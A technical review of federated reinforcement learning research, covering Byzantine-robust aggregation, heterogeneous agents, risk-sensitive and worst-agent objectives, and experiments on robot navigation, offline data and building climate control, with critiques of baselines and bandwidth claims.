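The theorem requires a large federation in which fewer than one agent in 16 is adversarial. For the paper's small test problem, with 10 states and 5 actions, it requires about 1,300 agents even if all are honest. The simulations used at most 1,000 agents, 10% of them adversarial, so the theorem doesn't cover the simulations. The prescribed number of groups would have been 1,449, more than the number of agents.

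Robust Fed-Q still came close to the correct Q-values in these simulations, and came closer with more agents, whereas plain averaging could give very inaccurate values. But the test was easy, because each adversarial agent added 10,000 to its reports when no Q-value in the problem could exceed 2. A simple range check would have caught the false reports.

### Learning from a single path

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, extend the method to agents without a simulator, each of which follows one path through the environment. The extension still assumes one common environment. Each agent averages the targets for the state-action pairs it happened to visit during a round, and the server replaces the median of means with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme reports. The error is now at most of order

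$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda NT}}+\frac{b}{\sqrt{\lambda T}}\right],$$

where $T$ counts an agent's steps and $\lambda$ is the share of them spent on the rarest state-action pair. The harm now grows with $b$ instead of $\sqrt b$. With 1% adversarial agents, it matches the noise at 10,000 agents instead of 100.

Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can avoid an error of order $b/((1-\gamma)\sqrt T)$, even if the server sees all the raw data. They construct two problems with slightly different answers in which the adversarial agents can make the reports statistically the same. The upper and lower bounds depend on $b$ and $T$ in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors, but their discount-factor terms differ by a factor of about 90 at $\gamma = 0.95$.

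The new theorem requires far fewer agents but a lot of data from each. For a problem the size of the earlier test, about 50 agents are enough, but each must take at least five million steps.

These figures assume that an agent's samples are independent, but consecutive states on a path are not. The proof of the single-path theorem therefore uses only every $\tau$-th transition from each agent, which raises the data requirement by a factor of $\tau$. Skipping transitions wasted data on a test problem with six states, where the theory prescribed using every 140th transition. With 8,400 transitions per agent, the error was 5.0 with skipping and 0.02 when all the transitions were used.

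Other tests were harder than the first paper's. With 2,000 agents, two corrupted ones made a plain average useless, while the trimmed mean stayed accurate. The trimmed mean also handled five adversarial agents that sent values only one standard deviation above the honest mean, which no range check would catch.

*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) began this line of research. Agents send the server gradients, which are proposed changes to the policy. The server picks a central gradient that is close to more than half of all the gradients, and keeps only those near it. The guarantee holds if fewer than half of the agents are adversarial. On a simulated running robot with three faulty agents out of ten, the method learned about as well as with ten good agents, whereas plain averaging did worse than a single agent learning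 alone.

*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan and Fan, 2024) removed the need for a trusted server. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) showed that attackers can still defeat the 2021 filter. It proposed training a separate policy in each group of agents and letting the policies vote on each action.

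### Faulty or merely unusual?

Fan and colleagues list the assumption that all agents are identical as a limitation of their method. The limitation is serious because these rules treat distance from the majority as a sign of a fault, so they can mistake an honest robot on an unusual track for a faulty one.

Suppose eight robots report that driving fast is worth 16.8 and two report 10.3. If the two are faulty, the honest mean is 16.8. If they are honest robots on an icy slope and two of the other eight are faulty, the honest mean is 15.2. The server receives the same ten messages in both cases, so any estimate will be wrong by at least 0.8 in one of them. Robust Fed-Q avoids this problem because more data bring all honest reports together. More data do not help here because the true values differ between honest robots.

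Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use the same kind of argument to prove a general limit for supervised learning, where agents fit a model to labelled examples. Let $g_i$ be the gradients of the honest agents and $g$ their mean. The honest agents may differ by

$$\text{average of } \|g_i-g\|^2 \;\le\; G^2+B^2\|g\|^2.$$

With $f$ adversarial agents out of $n$, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless $f/n$ is below $1/(2+B^2)$. Even below that limit, the unavoidable error is at least

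$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f},$$

where $\mu$ describes the curvature of the loss. If the agents are similar ($B=0$), a federation can tolerate almost half of its members being adversarial. At $B^2=2$ the limit falls to a quarter, and going from 10 to 20 adversarial agents out of 100 raises the minimum error sixfold. The proof uses strongly convex losses, which are rare in reinforcement learning, but the argument from identical messages doesn't depend on them. Every method therefore has to assume some limit on how much honest agents differ, as *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) points out.

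The best evidence on small federations comes from hospitals. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight aggregation rules on one federation of four hospitals and two federations with six members each. Median-type rules gave the least influence to whichever member sent the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease data, that member was the smallest hospital, but in the other two federations it tended to be a larger member.

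Malkani also measured how much accuracy a federation loses when a member's honest data disappear. In a skin-disease federation, one centre held 53% of the images. When that centre turned adversarial, under rules that count all members equally, the missing data reduced accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points and the attack itself by only 2.3 to 3.8. Wrongly excluding a large honest member could therefore reduce accuracy more than tolerating a well-contained attack.

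Some rules are also unsuitable for very small teams because they need at least five or seven members to tolerate a single fault. With four members and two faults, none of the robust rules Malkani examined is valid.

One way around the conflict is to combine only what honest agents have in common. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), agents share a representation of the data but keep their own output layers, much as in the personalised methods for reinforcement learning. As the shared representation improves, honest agents' updates to it become more alike, and the error bound contains no permanent term for differences between agents. This result is again for supervised learning, and the method would work for a robot fleet only if the robots shared this kind of structure.

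### Optimising for the worst-off member

Even with no faulty agents, a federation can neglect its unusual members. Federated reinforcement learning usually maximises the mean return over the agents' environments, as *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes. For the two robots that fail on 0% and 10% of fast steps, this means driving fast, which leaves the less reliable one with only 6.90. A worst-agent objective instead maximises the lowest return in the federation:

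$$\max_\pi\ \min_{i}\ V_i^\pi(s).$$

Both robots then drive slowly and earn 12 each. This lowers the mean from 13.45 to 12, and only the robot that never fails earns less than before. Separate policies would avoid that loss, so the objective is useful mainly when the fleet has to share one policy.

The worst-agent objective is a form of worst-case training in which the uncertainty set contains only the members' own kernels. It protects every current member but not a robot that joins later with a 15% failure rate. Choosing a member fixes the transition probabilities in all states at once, so the set is not rectangular and the usual robust Bellman equation doesn't apply.

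Searches for worst-agent objectives in federated learning turned up only supervised versions. *Boosting Fairness and Robustness in Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (2024) minimises the largest loss $g_i(\theta)$ of any agent by rewriting it as

$$\min_{\theta,\alpha}\ \alpha+\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\max\{g_i(\theta)-\alpha,\,0\},\qquad p_i>1.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a ceiling on the losses, and an agent adds a penalty only if its loss exceeds the ceiling. Because each $p_i$ is above 1, raising the ceiling always adds less to the objective than leaving an agent above it. The server can handle this form because, unlike a maximum, it is a sum over agents.

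A milder approach, q-fair federated learning, minimises the average of $F_i^{\,q+1}/(q+1)$, where $F_i$ is agent $i$'s loss. At $q=0$ this is the ordinary average, and larger values of $q$ give more weight to agents with high losses. If a robot's loss is 20 minus its value, the two robots switch from fast to slow driving once $q$ exceeds about 0.4.

All these objectives make false reports more dangerous. In a fleet of 100 robots that never fail, one false report of frequent breakdowns would make the whole fleet drive slowly under a worst-agent objective, leaving each robot worse off by 8. Q-fair learning enlarges the updates of agents with high losses, so the server cannot tell from an update's size whether it came from a struggling honest agent or an attacker. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse this weakness in *FUSE*.

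Sun and colleagues give the server 20 trusted, labelled examples per class. The server uses them to work out what update each class should produce, then rejects updates that are far too large or that don't fit any mixture of classes. In their tests on image and text classification, the method rejected at most 9.7% of the honest updates with high losses.

The method's theory assumes that honest agents differ only in their mixture of classes. The equivalent for robots would be a fleet whose tracks differ only in their proportions of dry, wet and icy surface, with a trusted sample of each. The server could still mistake an honest robot on a new surface for an attacker. Someone would then have to test the track with a trusted robot. In 100 fast steps, that robot would break down about five times if the reported 5% failure rate were true, and about once if the rate were 1%.

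### Bad outcomes that averaging hides

A robot can also do badly through bad luck, even in an environment it knows perfectly. If it fails on 1% of fast steps, driving fast gives an average return of 16.8, but the average over the worst tenth of cases is only 4.9. The 4.9 is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 10% level. To estimate it, an agent has to learn the whole distribution of returns instead of just the mean, which is the aim of distributional reinforcement learning.

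Federated averaging can distort such a distribution. Suppose one robot always earns 20, while another earns either 20 or nothing with equal probability. If the server averages the two distributions quantile by quantile, the lower half becomes 10 and the upper half stays at 20. The averaged distribution no longer includes the possibility of earning nothing, and it includes an outcome of 10 that neither robot ever experiences. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (Millard, Alm and colleagues, 2026) calls this mean-smearing and shows it in a simple one-step task.

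In their method, the agents share only the critic, the network that predicts the distribution of returns, and not their policies. Each agent improves its policy using both the mean return and the CVaR. It also stores its critic's recent predictions and combines them into a reference distribution, giving more weight to those that predict more severe bad outcomes. After each round of averaging, the agent limits further changes to its critic to keep it close to this reference. The server still takes a plain average of the critics' parameters, so the protection against smearing comes entirely from these steps by the agents.

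Millard and colleagues tested the method in six simulated warehouses with different layouts and hazards, and in five highway settings with different traffic. The table shows averages over 30 random seeds.

| Method | Warehouse return | Episodes with a catastrophe | Highway return | Episodes with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn alone | 483 | 3.2% | 23.2 | 81% |
| Average the critics | 555 | 2.4% | 27.8 | 74% |
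| Average the critics, use CVaR | 545 | 2.0% | 30.2 | 68% |
| Average the critics, use CVaR, limit changes | 436 | 1.7% | 31.2 | 65% |

The full method had the fewest catastrophes and accidents, but about half of the improvement over learning alone came from plain averaging. The benefit of sharing therefore outweighed the harm from smearing here. In the warehouses, the limit on changes lowered the return by a fifth, because entering a hazard zone rarely had consequences and avoiding it lost more reward than it saved. On the highway, agents that drove safely also earned high returns.

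The comparison includes no agents that learned alone with CVaR, so it doesn't show how much a cautious agent gains from the federation. These driving policies were also far from safe, with an accident rate of 65%.

### Combining uncertainty sets with federation

CVaR protects against bad luck in the environment an agent has learned, but not against errors in the transition kernel. Protecting against those errors would require an uncertainty set, and searches of the preprint literature found no method that combines one with federated learning. *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) comes close. It lets each agent's environment differ from a common model by a limited amount and shows that learning still works, but it doesn't optimise for the worst case. Farhat and colleagues study agents that guard against their own uncertainty sets,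 but these agents act together in one game and are not a federation.

For contamination sets, the mathematics of a combination would be simple. Suppose all agents start each update from the same values $V$, and an adversary controls a share $R$ of every transition. Averaging their worst-case expectations gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[(1-R)\,P_i\cdot V+R\,V_{\text{worst}}\right]=(1-R)\,\bar P\cdot V+R\,V_{\text{worst}},$$

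which is the worst-case expectation in the average environment. The server could therefore average robust updates just as it averages ordinary ones. Other sets lack this property in general. For total variation sets, the average of the agents' worst-case values can be higher than the worst-case value in the average environment.

Such a combination could let designers use a smaller radius. In the earlier example, each simulator has a failure rate of either 0% or 4%, and the real rate is 5%. A designer with one simulator needs a radius of 0.05 to be sure of covering the real rate. The average of 100 simulators is close to 2%, so a radius slightly above 0.03 would almost always be enough. Averaging removes most of the scatter between simulators, and the radius covers the error they share. The designer would still have to guess the size of that error and use a robust aggregation rule to stop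 a faulty agent from moving the centre of the set.

In a fleet where every robot stays in its own environment, the radius would also have to be large enough to include the environment furthest from the average. If half of the robots fail on 1% of fast steps and half on 5%, a radius of 0.02 around the average covers them all. A shared robust policy would then make every robot drive slowly. Compared with driving fast, the robots with the 5% failure rate would each gain 1.7, and the others would each lose 4.8.

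## What has been shown on robot teams and sensor networks?

Theorems about federated learning bound the error in a value function, but an operator cares more about how often a robot reaches its goal or how much energy a building uses. When experiments measure these outcomes, how good a federated method looks depends heavily on the baseline. Eight robots collect eight times as much data as one, so a federation can beat a robot that learns alone even if averaging parameters is a poor way to use the data. A more demanding baseline would train one policy on all the robots' data, or in one simulator with enough variety.

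### Navigation in easy and hard rooms

Lifelong federated reinforcement learning, introduced in 2019, was an early system for sharing navigation policies through a cloud server. *Beyond Easy Clients* (Tun, Thwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when some robots have easier surroundings than others. Robots in easy rooms soon stop improving, but a plain average across robots still gives them full weight.

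In the experiment, eight identical simulated wheeled robots each used a laser distance sensor (lidar) to drive to random goals in a walled arena five metres square. Four robots had empty arenas, two had 20 pillars that moved to new random positions in every episode, and two had 25 pillars in a fixed grid.

The method, FedDIA, gives more weight to robots that are still improving, especially in hard arenas. In each round, a robot measures the shared policy's return in its own arena, trains for 300,000 steps, and measures the return again. The server rescales the improvements to a number $I_i$ between 0 and 1. It also computes a difficulty $D_i$, which is 1 for the robot with the lowest return before training and 0 for the one with the highest. The weights are

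$$w_i\ \propto\ \exp\big(I_i\,(1+D_i)\big).$$

A robot that improved most in the hardest arena therefore gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that did not improve. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The five test layouts are the three kinds used in training and two new arrangements of pillars and walls. No robot trained in the furnished warehouse or living space.

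| Training | Five test layouts | Warehouse | Living space |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, empty arena | 20.1 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| One robot, fixed grid | 46.5 | 33.0 | 22.6 |
| One robot, changing layouts | 68.8 | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| Eight robots, weighted by return | 57.9 | 36.1 | 52.7 |
| Eight robots, plain average | 68.7 | 49.4 | 61.3 |
| Eight robots, FedDIA | 75.5 | 61.6 | 74.8 |

One robot trained on changing layouts, a form of domain randomisation, did as well on the five test layouts as the plain federation of eight, using an eighth of the data. It did worse than the federation in the furnished rooms, either because it had seen fewer kinds of layout or because it had less data. Tun and colleagues do not report the baseline that would distinguish these explanations, a single policy trained in all three kinds of arena for as many steps as the whole federation.

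The size of FedDIA's lead also depends on how the scores are averaged. The 75.5% figure gives every layout equal weight, although half of the robots worked in empty arenas. If each robot's own arena gets equal weight instead, FedDIA scores 87.4% and plain averaging 83.2%, so the lead shrinks from 6.8 to 4.2 points.

The evidence for the difficulty bonus is weak. In a smaller test with four robots, the full method succeeded in 36.4% of episodes, compared with 29.6% for weighting by improvement alone and 30.6% for weighting by difficulty alone. The standard deviations over three runs were between 5 and 8 percentage points. Making the bonus a quarter stronger lowered the success rate to 22.4%.

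When one of the robots in the grid arenas moved at random during training, FedDIA still succeeded in 75.6% of episodes, while plain averaging fell to 55.0%. The success rate of weighting by return rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with the faulty robot, which is hard to explain and suggests that three runs are too few to rank the methods precisely.

A robot that reported false returns would be a greater danger, because each robot reports its own. If it reported a huge improvement from a very low start, it would push the other robots' rescaled improvements close to zero and receive 51% of the weight.

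Nair, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *On Decentralizing Federated Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Robot Scenarios*, ran a smaller experiment without a server. Five simulated robots learned to avoid obstacles by Q-learning or SARSA, each in an arena with zero to four blocks. A small program carried a Q-table from one robot's computer to the next and averaged it with the local table at each stop. On the way back, it gave every robot the final result.

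If the procedure works as described, it gives the robots unequal influence. Averaging two tables at every stop gives the last robot, whose arena was the empty one, half of the total weight, the one before it a quarter, and the first two a sixteenth each. The program could have weighted the robots equally by counting the tables it had already combined.

Another version kept the larger of the two Q-values for each table entry. If the robots that fail on 0% and 10% of fast steps combined their tables this way, both would drive fast, because the reliable robot's values, 20 for a fast step and 19.6 for a slow one, would replace the other robot's.

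Nair and colleagues found that cumulative rewards and the sum of all Q-values both rose during federated training, although overestimation can also raise the Q-value sum. Robots that learned alone levelled off sooner. Nair and colleagues argue that the shared table would help a robot in an unfamiliar arena, but they did not test this.

### Selecting a policy instead of averaging

*Federated reinforcement learning for robot motion planning with zero-shot generalization* (Yuan, Xu and Zhu, 2024) presents FedGen, a method in which each learner sends the server its policy and an estimate of how well that policy performs. The server picks the best policy found so far instead of averaging. A learner that has stopped improving can switch to that policy and continue training from there.

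A run that reaches the goal after time $t$ costs $1-e^{-t}$, and a collision costs 1. If a learner tests a policy in $n$ random environments and finds an average cost of $y$, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ the true expected cost is at most

$$y+b,\qquad b=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

From this, Yuan and colleagues derive a guarantee that the robot will arrive safely in environments it has never seen, with a probability of at least $(1-\gamma)(1-y-b)$.

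In a test of the method, eight learners each drove a simulated four-wheeled robot through fields of 15 to 30 obstacles on uneven ground. With $n=10$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the margin $b$ is 0.51. The final policies had an average cost of about 0.37, so the guaranteed rate of safe arrival is only about 11%. The robots arrived safely in 94% of 10,000 new environments. Even with unlimited test environments, the guarantee would rise only to about 62%, because slow arrivals count as partial failures.

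The guarantee also requires the new environments to come from the same distribution as the training environments. It therefore covers new obstacle fields of the kind used in training, but not a mismatch between the simulator and the real robot.

The rate of safe arrival was 20.5% with one learner and 94.4% with eight. However, that one learner had the lowest rate of the eight when each trained alone. Four of the others reached between 93% and 95% alone, and the remaining three reached between 23% and 34%. The best learner reached 95.2% both alone and in the federation.

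All the learners drew their environments from the same distribution, so the unsuccessful ones had poor starting points or unlucky samples rather than harder tracks. A single robot could try several random starts and keep the best policy. If half of all starts succeed, four starts will include a success 94% of the time. The federation saves time by making these attempts in parallel, but the experiment doesn't test how it handles differences between robots.

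### Recorded data and a trial on a real robot

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded transitions. *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Rengarajan, Ragothaman and colleagues, 2024) applies federated learning to such data. All the agents have the same transition kernel and rewards, but different controllers collected their data, some good and some poor.

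Their algorithm, FEDORA, gives agent $i$ the weight

$$w_i\ \propto\ |D_i|\,e^{\beta J_i},$$

where $|D_i|$ is the size of its dataset, $J_i$ its own estimate of its policy's return, and $\beta$ a constant. The server averages both the policies and the critics with these weights. Offline critics tend to undervalue actions that are rare in their own data, so each agent trains towards the higher of its own and the shared critic's estimates. A penalty keeps its policy close to the shared one, and an agent relies less on its own data if training on them makes the shared policy worse.

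In simulation, 50 agents each had 5,000 transitions for one of three walking or running robots. Half of the datasets came from a fully trained controller and half from a partly trained one. FEDORA did as well as or better than a standard offline algorithm trained on the pooled data, and clearly better than plain federated averaging. In a test with ten agents and the Hopper robot, plain averaging did worse than having each agent learn alone.

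FEDORA outperformed training on pooled data, but pooling cannot be worse in principle, because a server with all the raw data, labelled by source, could run FEDORA itself. The pooled baseline did poorly because it kept its policy close to all the recorded actions, including the mediocre ones, whereas FEDORA reduced the weights of the agents with mediocre data to almost zero. Pooled training improved when better recordings were given more weight, though not to FEDORA's level. FEDORA also made about 15 times as many gradient steps in total.

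Weighting by return makes sense here because a low return indicates poor data. When environments differ, a low return may instead indicate a difficult track. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, as in most of FEDORA's experiments, the robot that never fails would get 2.2 times the weight of the robot that fails on 10% of fast steps, even if both had learned perfectly. In the navigation study, weighting by return did much worse than plain averaging.

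Rengarajan and colleagues also tested FEDORA on a real TurtleBot, a small two-wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They recorded 20 real-world datasets of 300 data points each, using four controllers of different quality. FEDORA's policy reached the target and avoided the obstacle, while three versions of federated averaging and a method that shares only part of the policy network all failed.

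This trial is evidence that the weighting can recover good behaviour from mixed recordings. It is weaker evidence that federation is needed, because the trial had no comparison with training on pooled data. The best of the four controllers, which the researchers had trained in a simple simulator, could already reach its goal without collisions. The robot also sent its position and lidar readings over a wireless network to a computer that chose its actions, so its raw data left the robot anyway.

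### Sensor networks and buildings

Beikmohammadi and colleagues use sensor networks only to motivate their theory, and Kidane and Dargie did not train a controller on their radio measurements. Neither study therefore tests whether a learned controller for a sensor network would handle differences between sites.

Building control comes closer, since a controller acts on readings from fixed sensors and every site has its own conditions. In *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems*, Hagström, Garg and Oliveira (2024) trained heating and cooling controllers for 11 simulated data centres. The buildings were identical, but each had the weather of a different place, including Bogotá, Tokyo and Sydney. The controllers chose temperature settings every 15 minutes for 15 simulated years, and a server averaged their parameters.

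In Helsinki's climate, which was left out of training, the shared controller used 0.919 gigawatt-hours a year and kept the temperature between 18 and 27 °C with less than one 15-minute violation a year on average. All 11 controllers trained in a single climate used more energy there. The shared controller also varied less between training runs, and did better than the separate controllers even in their own training climates.

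Sharing may have reduced performance so little partly because the building responds to heating and cooling in the same way everywhere. The controllers observe the outdoor temperature, humidity and a forecast, which capture much of the difference between climates, so a single policy can heat in cold weather and cool in hot weather. Buildings with different insulation or faulty valves would be a harder test, because the same action in the same observed conditions would have different results.

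The comparison also does not show what caused the improvement. The federation had 11 times as much data as each separate controller, and its data covered far more varied weather. Hagström and colleagues did not train one controller on the pooled data, or in a simulator that switched between the 11 climates. Both were possible because all the buildings were simulated. Qu and colleagues' robust building controllers addressed similar changes in season and climate without federation.

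Learning in real buildings would be difficult. At the learning rate that gave the best final controller, the shared controller took 12 to 25 weeks to almost eliminate temperature violations. A rate ten times higher cut this to three weeks but produced a much worse final controller. Hagström and colleagues consider the early violations unacceptable and suggest training in simulation or on historical data first. They also describe a 2022 study by Fujita and colleagues in which federation helped a similar controller learn faster, but it still performed poorly when it also had to manage a battery.

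Rengarajan and colleagues tested FEDORA on CityLearn, a simulator of thermal energy storage in residential buildings. They used ten datasets, half from a good controller and half from a poor one. FEDORA again did better than training on the pooled data. As with the walking robots, the datasets differed mainly in quality, so the test doesn't show how well federation works when the buildings differ.

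### Teams in a shared space

In these federated studies, each agent has its own environment. Robots that work together face additional mismatches, which sharing parameters may not help with. For example, the craft robots of Zhao and colleagues finish their actions at different times.

Besides the building task, Zhao and colleagues tested a contest in which two teams of cars competed for scarce blocks. They counted a game as a success if either team completed its structure. The success rate fell from 73% in the fast training simulator to 43% in the more realistic one with asynchronous actions. Random stops during training raised it to 47%, or one more success in 30 games. Starting some training episodes from states recorded in the realistic simulator raised it to 53%, and using both methods raised it to 67%.

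The recorded states came from only three runs, each cut into five segments, so 15 starting states were enough for these gains. With 30 test games per method, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues also ran their policies on physical cars. One car entered the other team's area and raised a block to obstruct it, as in simulation, but the paper gives no success rates for these tests.

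This method needs recordings of the whole team, because one car's data would not show how the cars' actions overlap. The engineers trained all the policies centrally, a natural choice since they controlled every car and both simulators.

Team members can also have different sensors. In *DC-Ada*, Alqithami (2026) studies four robots in a simple two-dimensional simulator. They share a policy trained with a full set of sensors, but in the hardest case one robot has only lidar, one has only a colour camera, one has only a depth camera, and the fourth has a weak lidar and both kinds of camera image. The physics is the same for all of them, so the mismatch is in perception, not in the transition kernel. A missing lidar can be dangerous because the simulator replaces its readings with the maximum range, which is the same input the policy would receive if there were free space in every direction.

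DC-Ada leaves the shared policy unchanged and gives each robot a small network that corrects its observations before they reach the policy. To adapt one robot, the team repeats the following steps:

1. It runs a quarter-length episode with the present correction.
2. It tries eight random changes to the correction, each in an episode with the same starting conditions.
3. It keeps the best change if the team's return was higher than without it.

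The robots share only the team's return, not observations or gradients. In the mapping task, however, that return depends on how much ground the whole team has covered and how far apart the robots are, so a real team would need to combine its maps and positions to compute it.

The trials also take up about three quarters of the robots' experience. Adapting all four robots once takes 36 short runs, or 4,500 steps in total, and this happens after every three normal episodes of at most 500 steps each. Repeating the same starting conditions is easy in a simulator, but on hardware someone would have to reset the robots and their surroundings 36 times for each adaptation.

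Alqithami found that no method was best on every task. In a simulated warehouse, rescaling each observation by its running mean and variance, which requires no communication, earned the highest rewards. In mapping with very different sensors, the unchanged policy earned the highest reward, but DC-Ada most clearly increased the share of episodes in which the team covered 75% of the area, and this gain persisted with added noise and delay.

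The task's design may explain this conflict. The team earns reward on every step for the area covered so far and for staying spread out. Because the episode ends as soon as coverage reaches 75%, a team that finishes early can earn less than one that never finishes.

Alqithami compared DC-Ada with other ways of adapting an existing policy, but not with a policy trained on many random combinations of sensors. Such a policy could learn to recognize a missing lidar before deployment, without any trials by the robot team.

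### Could the data have been pooled?

Only Rengarajan and colleagues compared federation with pooled data. The table lists the baselines in the five federated studies.

| Study | Agents | What differed | Learning alone | Pooled data | One policy trained in varied environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tun and colleagues | 8 | Obstacle layout | Yes | No | Partly, one robot with changing pillars |
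| Nair and colleagues | 5 | Number of obstacles | Yes | No | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | 8 | Random samples only | Yes | No | Yes, each learner alone |
| Rengarajan and colleagues | 10 to 50 | Quality of recorded data | Yes, in simulation | Yes, in simulation | No |
| Hagström and colleagues | 11 | Weather | Yes | No | No |

Sharing parameters instead of data does not always save bandwidth, although limited bandwidth is a common argument for federation. The next table compares the size of the parameters and the data in three of the studies, measured as a count of individual numbers. The figure for the buildings assumes one learning update per 15-minute step and a policy network with two layers of 256 units, as in the other two studies.

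| Study | Parameters sent per agent and round | Raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Tun and colleagues | 98,000 | 38 million per round |
| Rengarajan and colleagues, Hopper | 140,000 | 130,000 in the whole dataset |
| Hagström and colleagues | 73,000 | 550 per round |

For the navigating robots, sending parameters instead of observations reduces the traffic by a factor of almost 400. However, a real robot would take more than three hours to drive the 300,000 steps of one round, so sending all its observations would need only about 100 kilobits per second. Ordinary Wi-Fi can carry that easily, although the slowest long-range sensor radios cannot.

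For the recorded Hopper data, one message is larger than an agent's entire dataset. Each agent sends about 400 such messages over the 1,000 rounds, so pooling the data once would take about 1/400 of the traffic. A building would also send far more parameters than data. Federation saves bandwidth when agents collect a lot of data between rounds, as with camera images or fast control loops, but not when a sensor reports a few numbers every 15 minutes.

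Privacy is sometimes a stronger reason not to pool data. A cleaning robot's data can reveal the layout of a home, and a car's data can reveal where its driver lives and works. Companies may also refuse to share recordings from their sites. But these experiments used simulated data or recordings the researchers made themselves, so privacy did not rule out testing a pooled baseline.

Sending parameters instead of data also doesn't guarantee privacy. In FedDIA, every robot reports how well the shared policy performs in its workplace, which indicates how cluttered that workplace is. None of the five studies measured how much an outsider could learn from the parameters themselves.
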